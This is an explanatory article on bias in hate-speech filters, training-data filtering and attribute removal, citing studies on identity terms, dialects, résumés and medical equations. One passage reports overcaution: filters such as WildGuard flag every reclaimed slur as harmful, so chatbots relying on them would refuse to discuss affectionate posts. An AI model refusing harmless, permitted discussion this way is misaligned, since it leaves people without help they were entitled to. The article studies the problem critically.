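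In these tests, a false positive is a harmless text that the service flags as hateful. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection in which much of the hate is implicit, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's service missed fewer hateful texts (35.5%) but flagged more harmless ones (39.1%). On HateXplain, a collection of short, more explicit posts, all five services flagged over 40% of the harmless ones.

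The errors were very uneven across groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were hateful and half were harmless, so the service flagged at least 185 harmless texts.

That could happen because the texts about one group are harder to judge, so Hartmann and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test. This compares a system's results on two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership. They swapped one identity term in a sentence for another, such as a minority group for the corresponding majority. In every set of sentences, the services gave higher hate scores to terms for LGBTQIA+ people than to the majority equivalents. The services showed little such bias for Asian people, and often gave lower scores to terms for Latino people than to the majority equivalent.

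The likely cause is the data used to train such classifiers. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral identity terms had the label "hate speech". A classifier trained on data like that can reduce its errors by treating "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of hate speech. It then mislabels harmless sentences that contain these words, including those in which gay people or Muslims describe their own lives.

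Pleasant words cause the opposite mistake. Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision and found that "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts get past OpenAI's filter. One ToxiGen sentence links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur and names no group, so a filter that relies on slurs and group names has little basis for flagging it.

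Some of the measured error comes from wrong labels in the dataset. Two of the researchers reread samples of the mistakes and sometimes judged that the label was wrong, not the service. But they did so in at most 13% of their verdicts on any service's false positives, far too few to explain the pattern.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, which covered nine identity groups and five services, most of them designed for AI-generated text. The filters wrongly blocked identity-related text more often than other text, for reasons that differed by group. For example, they tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, and were more likely to flag text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful.

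### Reclaimed slurs and needless refusals

Reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are the hardest case for any filter. Chance and Chang tested eight language models, four general-purpose and four that companies built or adapted for moderation, on 300 social media posts from the collection in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). There were 100 posts for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

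A program that answered "reclaimed" every time would therefore have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 for agreement with the community's majority view, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was negative.

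The comparison is a little unfair because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt only defined the task for the models. The systems were also fairly old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Still, a moderator on a real platform often doesn't know who the author is either.

These mistakes matter for chatbots as well as social media, because developers use the same kind of filter on what people type to a model. For instance, ChatGPT uses OpenAI's moderation tool to filter hate speech, according to Hartmann and colleagues. When such a filter flags a harmless message, the chatbot may refuse to answer. In Chance and Chang's test, WildGuard, a filter from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as a harmful request. A chatbot that refused whatever WildGuard flagged would refuse to discuss any of those posts, including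 the affectionate ones. The test covered only the filter, however, and a finished chatbot might apply it more leniently.

Chance and Chang also tried to correct ShieldGemma, Google's filter, by rewriting its instructions. Its policy is written in ordinary text, so they added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate it. The filter's score for spotting reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 out of 1, the largest improvement in the test. But the new wording also lowered its harm estimates for derogatory posts, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang concluded that the filter had mostly become more permissive, and was no better at telling derogatory uses from reclaimed ones. They couldn't try the same change on WildGuard or LlamaGuard 3, because users can't change those filters' policies through the prompt.

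## Filtering training data with word lists and classifiers

Developers can filter the text or images used to train a model so that it learns from less offensive material. This changes the model itself, whereas filtering its outputs does not. The side effects are harder to spot than a refused message, because users can't tell which documents the developers removed.

### By address, by word or by classifier

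Most language models learn largely from web pages, often taken from Common Crawl, a public archive. Developers filter these pages automatically because there are far too many for people to read. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) describe three ways to do this.

An address filter drops every page on a listed website, such as a known pornography site. It doesn't check the text, so it misses offensive writing on ordinary sites. A word-list filter drops any page that contains a listed word, and a classifier filter drops any page whose toxicity score is too high. Many developers combine these methods.

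A word list does more damage when it filters training data than when it filters outputs. A listed word blocks one search in a photo app, but it removes a whole document from training data, so a single use of the word "sex" excludes a 3,000-word guide to pregnancy.

Developers still have good reasons to filter training data. OpenAI believes it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. Arnett and colleagues add that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's output filters, so safety work on such models has to start with the data.

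### What C4's word list removed

The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers made it from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl and used it to train the language model T5. They dropped every page containing a word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without this step to see what it removed.

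The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, a use about as harmless as the pronoun block in Gmail's Smart Compose. As a filter for C4, it cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8%, but it removed 21% of the text because long documents are more likely to contain a listed word. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for those that stayed.

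Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

They also ranked 22 terms for groups of people by how strongly each was associated with removal, but did not give a removal rate for each. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", ranked highest, above words for race and ethnicity. When they read a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

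The differences between dialects were very large. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, to guess the variety of English in each document.

| Variety of English | Share of documents that the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

After filtering, the model classed 97.8% of C4 as white-aligned English and only 0.07% as African American English.

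These figures depend on a rather unreliable dialect model. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English read texts from C4 that the same model had assigned to that dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so the 42% is partly a removal rate for web pages about rap. The basic finding is still supported by a separate program that detects 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". Deas and colleagues found that all 17 were rarer after filtering.

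The word list also did some good, because the annotators were more likely to judge a text stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce if the list had removed it. They still judged about a quarter of the remaining texts to be stereotyped, though they rarely agreed on which ones. Many texts got through because the writer had misspelled a listed word or replaced letters with asterisks.

### How a filter shrinks a group's share

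Suppose a corpus has a million documents, and members of some group wrote 50,000 of them, or 5%. A filter removes 40% of the group's documents and 6% of everyone else's. That leaves 30,000 from the group and 893,000 from others, so the group's share falls to 30,000 ÷ 923,000, or about 3.25%. In general, if the group's share is *s* and the filter removes a fraction *r* of its documents and *q* of the others, the new share is

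$$s' = \frac{s(1-r)}{s(1-r) + (1-s)(1-q)}$$

The share stays at 5% only if *r* and *q* are equal. The overall removal rate in this example is 7.7%, which seems harmless, so an engineer who checked only that number wouldn't notice the problem.

The effects of filters also compound. If a second filter removes the same fractions of the remaining text, the group's share drops to 2.1%. A developer who applies an address list, a word list and a classifier in turn could lose most of a small group's text even if no single step looks extreme.

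### Filtering the images for DALL·E 2

OpenAI found a similar effect in images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company prepared hundreds of millions of captioned images for DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from text. OpenAI trained classifiers to detect violent and sexual images, starting with a few hundred examples of each and adding human labels for difficult cases. It then set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

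To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When prompted with "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, while the second produced almost exclusively men.

Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes for the difference. The original collection may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may themselves have been biased.

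OpenAI's remedy was reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more and others for less. In its post's example, half the pictures in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, so counting every dog picture twice restores the balance.

Real images don't come sorted into cats and dogs, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, with equal numbers of each. The weight for an image *x* is

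$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. This ratio estimates how much more common such images were before filtering. OpenAI wanted the classifier to pick up broad categories, such as pictures of women, so it kept the classifier weak. A powerful one might have learned exactly which images the filters remove.

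With the weights applied, the changes in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, in opposite directions. After further training with the weights, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a problem.

Reweighting works quite well for a method that takes little effort, but it only undoes the filter's damage. The model trained on unfiltered data already drew too few female chief executives, and OpenAI later dealt with the mix of people in DALL·E 2's pictures separately. Reweighting also can't restore removed documents. In the corpus example above, giving each of the group's surviving documents a weight of about 1.57 would bring its share back to 5%, but the model would still learn from 30,000 different documents instead of 50,000. If the filter had removed everything the group wrote about sexual health, no weight would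 bring that material back.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company relaxed its earlier broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful images. This kept more training data and reduced the bias against producing images of women, though the card doesn't say by how much.

### What happens to the model

A group's smaller share of the data matters mainly if the model gets worse at handling that group's language. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by filtering C4 further with Perspective's toxicity scores and training a new model on each version. They had each model generate 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded how often at least one scored as toxic.

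| Highest score allowed in the training data | Share of C4 kept | Toxic result, harmless prompts | Toxic result, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering the training data reduces toxicity, but with diminishing returns. The strictest filter discarded more than three quarters of the corpus, and the model still often produced something toxic. Filtering the outputs instead of the training data worked better, lowering the rate to 5% for harmless prompts and 31% for toxic ones. Reducing toxicity also made the models worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After Welbl and colleagues applied strong measures, human readers often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, so some of the later gains may not be real.

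In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested how much detoxifying a model after training worsens its predictions. They made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic in several ways, including further training on harmless text and steering its word choices with a toxicity classifier. They then measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure of each next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

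With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of another method, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times. The tweets in the two dialects were matched versions of each other, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap.

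The cause was the labels, which linked identity terms with abuse, as the labels in HateXplain do. People unfamiliar with African American English had also often marked it as toxic, so any method that learns from such labels will avoid the dialect too. GPT-2 is a very old model, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about a chatbot in 2026, but the same problem can arise wherever developers use labels like these.

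### What current filters exclude

Outsiders often can't check what the newest models' filters remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Many recent reports didn't mention filtering for harm, and Google's report on its Gemma models covered it in a few general sentences.

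They therefore tested seven published filters on web pages from August 2024, counting mentions of people whose sex and origin they could look up. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonised countries, it removed 3% for women and 1.6% for men. The toxicity classifiers each removed under 1% of the mentions in every group, but also tended to remove mentions of women more often. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from the filters working as intended.

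Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users recommended, had the opposite effect. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. It also let through 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

Quality filters can still disadvantage a dialect. Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white-aligned English. In the 12 corpora they studied, the dialect made up at most about 0.18% of documents. Better filters wouldn't fully solve this. Most of the 16 were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than rap lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are online.

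*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four training-data filters with three guardrails, the classifiers that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, C4's list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often. Two of them, from Alibaba and the SALAD-Bench project, agreed moderately well with C4's list overall. Filters can therefore remove text about a group before training, and guardrails can block similar text when someone uses the model.

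Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One flagged sentence, from a film review, praised a "baby dyke" and a drag queen as the film's most compelling characters. The 88.5% figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong, because the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two readers are also too few to settle what counts as harmful.

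### Alternatives to word lists

Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web text. One alternative tries to detect what a document is arguing. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short "trigger phrases" that sum up views they wanted to exclude, such as a white supremacist slogan. They appended each phrase to the opening of each document and used a language model to calculate how likely the phrase was to come next. A racist slogan is more likely to follow the opening of a racist essay than that of a recipe, even if the essay contains no slurs.

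Eleven of their colleagues checked the results by hand. Among the documents with the highest scores, 9.4% were harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But 83% were harmless, and 5.9% either argued against racism or explained it, compared with 0.8% of the rest. The method is good at finding pages about racism but less good at distinguishing pages that promote it from pages that oppose it. It worked better for politics than for sexism or homophobia. Ngo and colleagues used it on top of a word list, which they had edited to avoid removing text that merely mentioned identity. Models trained on data filtered both ways produced less toxic text than models trained on data filtered with the word list alone.

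A word list ignores context, so it would delete a discrimination ruling against a supervisor if the judge quoted the slur the supervisor used. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, collected 256 gigabytes of legal text and proposed that developers learn from how courts treat offensive words. Lawyers and judges may quote a slur as evidence but face discipline for using one themselves. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that current filters aren't precise enough to apply this rule. They also note that models read text in pieces, so if a long quotation fills a whole piece, the model learns from it as if somebody were saying it directly.

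Arnett and colleagues keep nearly all the text and change the worst of it. They work with out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. There is so little of this text that deleting it is a serious loss, and word lists often wrongly flag harmless text. In one collection of old newspapers, for example, "bitch" always meant a female animal.

Their classifier, Celadon, scores each text from 0 to 3 on each of five problems: racism, sexism, religious bias, bias against disabled people, and violence. Texts with a low total stay as they are. Texts that total 4 to 6, or that score 3 on one problem and 0 on the rest, get a content warning written by Llama 3.1, a Meta language model. Llama rewrites texts that total 7 or more to remove the toxicity while staying close to the original style.

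Rewriting saves the harmless parts of a document that a word list would have thrown away. It can also falsify the document, since Llama sometimes turned a text that was bigoted throughout into one arguing the opposite. A model trained only on the rewritten version would misrepresent what people wrote in 1850. A rewriter that misclassifies a dialect as abuse, as many classifiers do, could also replace it with standard English. Arnett and colleagues didn't train a language model on the rewritten corpus, so its effect on a model's behaviour remains untested.

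## Removing sensitive attributes from the inputs

The simplest way to make a system neutral is to delete the column that records race or sex. Computer scientists call this "unawareness" or "blindness". The model never receives the sensitive attribute, so it can't apply a rule such as "subtract points if the applicant is a woman".

### Why organisations do it

Removing sex from a model's inputs guarantees that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same score, and anyone can check this by reading the list of inputs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* gives the example of lenders that leave race, gender and ethnicity out of credit scores to comply with fair lending rules and keep a record of the exclusion for regulators.

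Companies remove sensitive attributes in large part out of legal caution, because a company that never gave its model an applicant's race is harder to accuse of deciding by race. Privacy is another reason, since a company can't leak or misuse information it doesn't hold. But a company that doesn't know its applicants' race can't compare selection rates by race, so it may never find out whether the policy worked.

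*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compares removing sensitive attributes to having musicians audition for an orchestra behind a curtain. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still give away their sex, so orchestras often also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. Similarly, removing the column that records a sensitive attribute is easy, but most datasets contain many other clues to it.

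### How proxies bring the gap back

In the hiring example, a model that takes each applicant's group as an input will predict a hiring rate of 0.60 for group A and 0.30 for group B, regardless of district.

Suppose the engineers delete the group column and keep district. The model now predicts each district's overall hiring rate, 0.54 for the north and 0.36 for the south. Since 80% of group A lives in the north and 80% of group B in the south, the average scores are

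$$A:\ 0.8\times0.54+0.2\times0.36=0.504 \qquad B:\ 0.2\times0.54+0.8\times0.36=0.396$$

Deleting the group column shrinks the gap in average scores from 0.30 to 0.108. If the employer selects everyone who scores above 0.5, it selects everyone in the north, which includes 80% of group A and 20% of group B. That is a wider gap than the one in the employer's own records. Deleting the column still helped, because with it the same cut-off would have selected all of A and none of B.

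Real applications contain many proxies. Suppose the employer also records each applicant's school and sports club. Each indicates the correct group 80% of the time, and all three proxies are independent within a group. If *p* is the probability that an applicant belongs to A given the model's inputs, the best prediction is 0.30 + 0.30*p*.

| Proxies pointing to A | Probability of belonging to A | Predicted hiring rate | Share of A | Share of B |
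|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.595 | 51.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.540 | 38.4% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.360 | 9.6% | 38.4% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.305 | 0.8% | 51.2% |

The gap in average scores is now about 0.20, and a cut-off of 0.5 selects about 90% of A and 10% of B. With enough proxies of this kind, the gap would return almost to 0.30, its size before the deletion.

Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because the remaining inputs contain the same information as the deleted one. A model can learn to use a proxy without anyone intending it to, because training rewards it for using whatever predicts the label, and in these records group membership does. Inputs that reveal little individually can also reveal group membership in combination. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of the language a family speaks at home, which is a much better clue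 to whether they are immigrants once you also know which country they live in.

### What counts as proxy discrimination

People who object to proxy discrimination often mean different things by it. Tschantz compared the definitions in earlier work and broke them into several relationships between the input, the sensitive attribute and the model's output. Five of these relationships are easy to see in the version of the hiring example with only district.

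| Relationship | Meaning | District in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The input can predict the attribute | It points to the right group 80% of the time |
| Use | The input affects the output | Northerners score 0.18 higher |
| Bottom-line impact | Results differ between groups | The employer selects 80% of A and 20% of B |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the input because it predicts the attribute | District predicts hiring only because it predicts group |
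| Substitution | The model uses the input because the attribute is missing | A model that knew the group would ignore district |

District meets all five, so almost everyone would call this proxy discrimination. The result of a genetic test for the sickle cell variant is also correlated with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia will rely on it heavily, with different results for different races. But the test is far more informative about the disease than race is, and Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race at all.

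If correlation were enough to make an input a proxy, nearly every input would be one, and removing them all would leave the model with almost nothing to use. Tschantz concludes that no single definition of "proxy" is right and that the term covers a group of related concerns. For an engineer, it is usually more useful to ask why the model relies on an input, because the reason is what distinguishes district from the genetic test.

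### Biographies without names or pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested unawareness on text. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and removed the opening sentence of each, which stated the person's occupation. They then trained three kinds of model to predict the occupation from the remaining text. Recruiters make similar judgments when they search the web for candidates.

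With names and pronouns included, a simple model that registers only which words a text contains recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model recognised. A recruiter who relied on it would get a list even more male-dominated than the profession. Across occupations, the model was generally worse at recognising whichever sex was in the minority.

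The researchers then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", and retrained the models. The gaps between men and women shrank while overall accuracy stayed about the same, a success for such a simple fix. But some gaps were still very large, and they tended to disadvantage whichever sex was in the minority in an occupation. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

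De-Arteaga and colleagues trained other models to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies, to see how much information about it was left. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, so that knowing someone was a nurse wouldn't help. The models were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Men and women in the same job evidently describe themselves differently, or specialise in different things.

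### Race in medical scans

Medical scans have no race column to delete, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. The chest X-ray models had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

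Nobody has worked out exactly what information the models use. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55 and the patient's diagnoses at most 0.61. Blanking out any one of nine squares of the image made hardly any difference. The models even did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

Banerjee and colleagues also froze a network they had trained only to detect disease, then trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal numbers. The new layer reached 0.86 for Black patients. So a network can carry information about race even when nobody trained it to predict race.

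This doesn't happen with every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that models could accurately predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but not race. Any success they had with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between the groups.

Finding information about race in a disease model doesn't show that the model uses it to diagnose people, because only the new final layer was trained to detect race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in single-disease models as in a model trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. That suggests the information is mostly a by-product of learning to process images, and that the diagnoses depend on it little or not at all.

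Other models do seem to use information about race. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) describes a more direct test. Researchers trained many versions of a model that detects enlarged hearts, varying how much information about race each one carried. Fairness, measured by comparing error rates, depended strongly on how much the model carried, with a correlation of 0.469. Some of the fairer versions also detected enlarged hearts about as well as the others.

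A model's use of demographic information isn't always a fault. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) distinguishes a model that takes a demographic shortcut from one that responds to biology shared by the demographic trait and the disease. For example, a model that detects a disease of old age from signs of ageing may be relying on medically relevant evidence.

### Anonymised résumés

For years, employers have removed names from job applications to prevent discrimination by human recruiters. Language models are much better than most recruiters at combining small clues from the rest of the page, so in 2026 several teams tested whether the practice still works.

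Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, started with 100 AI-written résumés for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each, identical except for the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies at the end. These details suggested that the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, one version might mention volunteering at a mosque, and another might mention building custom PCs.

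All the models tested could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, with scores of 0.925 to 0.997 out of 1. Languages alone were enough to identify it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 on ethnicity with all the clues present and 0.130 after the researchers removed language, the last remaining clue. Identifying gender depended on activities and hobbies instead.

The models also treated the groups differently. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each version with a plain résumé that lacked the extra section, and separately score every version out of 100. On average, the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was 6 to 7 percentage points, both in how often their résumés won the comparison and in how often they got the top score for a job. Résumés suggesting Chinese and Caucasian applicants tended to do best and those suggesting Malay and Indian applicants worst, and this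 order was broadly similar across models.

An employer might respond by deleting the languages line. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested what would happen if every applicant listed only English. Its 620 résumé versions, for professional jobs in Sydney, differed only in their descriptions of community work, activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases on average. They always identified it when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models.

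Yet the scores hardly changed. Any score difference from the Anglo-Australian versions that the minority versions had in common was under 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also recommended every applicant for the shortlist.

| | Tan and colleagues | Chen and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Base résumés | 100, Singapore | 20, Sydney |
| Models | 18, commercial and open-weight | 9, open-weight |
| Languages listed | Differ between groups | English for everyone |
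| Main outcome | Who wins or gets the top score | Average score |
| Difference between groups | 6 to 7 percentage points | Under 0.13 points out of 100 |

The two numbers in the last row seem to conflict because they measure different things. Suppose a model gives every version of a résumé 85 for 90 jobs out of 100, and for the other 10 gives the Chinese version 86 and the Malay version 85. Their average scores differ by 0.1. But the Chinese version gets the top score for all 100 jobs and the Malay version for 90, a gap of 10 percentage points. An employer who interviews only the top scorers would care about the second number.

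Chen and Xiao also looked at top scores, but with only 20 base résumés the results were too noisy to be useful, and the order of the groups varied from model to model. Their study is quite good evidence that, in these models, recognising someone's background doesn't automatically change their score by much. It isn't evidence that the effect is zero, since by their own account their screening measures can't separate the effect of a faint clue from ordinary noise.

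They also found that a badly designed test can show bias that isn't there. When they made models pick one of two résumés, the models mostly picked whichever came first. One comparison with the Anglo-Australian versions produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, most models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie and the disparity disappeared. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and swapped the order of the résumés, so this problem probably doesn't explain their result.

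Language may explain this. In a smaller test by Tan and colleagues, where the résumés differed only in the stated language, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models. A model might reasonably treat Mandarin as useful for work in Singapore, although none of the job advertisements asked for it. The studies also differed in countries, groups and models, which could matter too. Neither study used real applicants, so neither measures the rate of discrimination in actual hiring.

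AI can also add clues that the applicant never wrote. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave language models 30 anonymous German job profiles and had them write a résumé for each under 40 names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple word-counting classifier still correctly identified whether the name had been male or female for 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67% of those from Qwen 8B, an open model. It did little better than chance at identifying whether the name had been German or Turkish.

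Gender was recoverable mostly from the choice between words with the same meaning. Under women's names the models tended to write *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, while under men's names ChatGPT more often used a form of *Fachmann* and Gemini more often used *Profi*. Leininger and colleagues measured only whether gender was recoverable, not whether anyone lost a job because of it. They advise applicants to leave their names out of the prompt when an AI writes their résumés, which is sensible even without that evidence.

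### When deletion helps and when it backfires

Many researchers are too harsh in treating unawareness as a beginner's mistake. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) trained models with and without a sensitive attribute on US census data and records of Swiss job seekers. Dropping the attribute never reduced accuracy by more than 1%, and it narrowed the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80%.

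Their explanation starts from logistic regression, a simple and very common model that adds up points for each input and converts the total into a probability. If sex is one of the inputs, every woman might lose the same number of points. The conversion is steepest around 50%, so a penalty that takes a very strong candidate from 95% to 90% takes a borderline one from 68% to 50%. A cut-off at 50% then turns a modest average difference into a large difference in decisions.

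In one of their examples, a model predicted whether people in New York earn at least $50,000, using only education and sex. In effect, men needed an associate's degree to be selected and women needed a master's degree, and the model selected 47.7% of the men and 21.2% of the women. Without sex as an input, it selected 38.9% of the men and 44.9% of the women, because more of the women had advanced degrees. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

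Höltgen and Oliver also looked at a system proposed for Austria's employment service, which gave women lower scores and denied costly training to people with the poorest job prospects. Its defenders said it merely reflected the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver approximated the system using the Swiss data and found that dropping gender from a model based on decision trees reduced the gap in who would lose access to training from 4.4 percentage points to 1.6, while the model ranked people almost as well as before.

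Removing a sensitive attribute can also make a model more biased and less accurate. Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, invented a hiring dataset in which women tended to have less experience than equally suitable men. Women were about 34% of the applicants and 27% of those the model selected. When the researchers removed gender from the inputs, women's share of those selected fell to 17% and accuracy dropped from 77% to 74%.

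The original model corrected for the difference in experience by giving men a lower score than women with the same experience. Without gender as an input, the model could no longer distinguish suitable women with short careers from unsuitable men with equally short ones. The data is artificial, so the size of the effect means little, but the mechanism is plausible wherever career breaks reduce people's work experience.

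The two results are consistent because deleting an attribute helps a disadvantaged group if the model was using it to lower their scores, and hurts them if the model was using it to correct for an input that makes them look worse than they are. An engineer usually can't tell which is true without training and comparing both versions. Neither version fixes a bad label. For example, the hospital software didn't use race as an input, but it still underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted costs.

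### Race in clinical equations

Medicine has tried removing race from a calculation used on real patients. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function.

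The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the United States, adults can generally start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A white patient whose blood test gave an estimate of 18 would qualify, but the multiplier would raise a Black patient's estimate from the same test result to 20.9, which is too high.

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) presents a replacement for the equation that used race and compares both with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in everyone else, while the new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else.

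Removing race from the kidney function estimate reversed the error for Black patients and increased it for others. Black patients now qualify sooner for specialist care and transplants, which matters a great deal given how long they had waited. But an estimate that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce its dose, and one that is too high can delay a diagnosis. The best solution was to add a second blood marker, cystatin C, which made the race-free estimate more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups.

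Removing race and ethnicity from a model's inputs can widen the gap in error rates between groups. Khor and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared models with and without these attributes. The model without them missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among white patients. The model that included them missed 9.2% and 7.9%, respectively.

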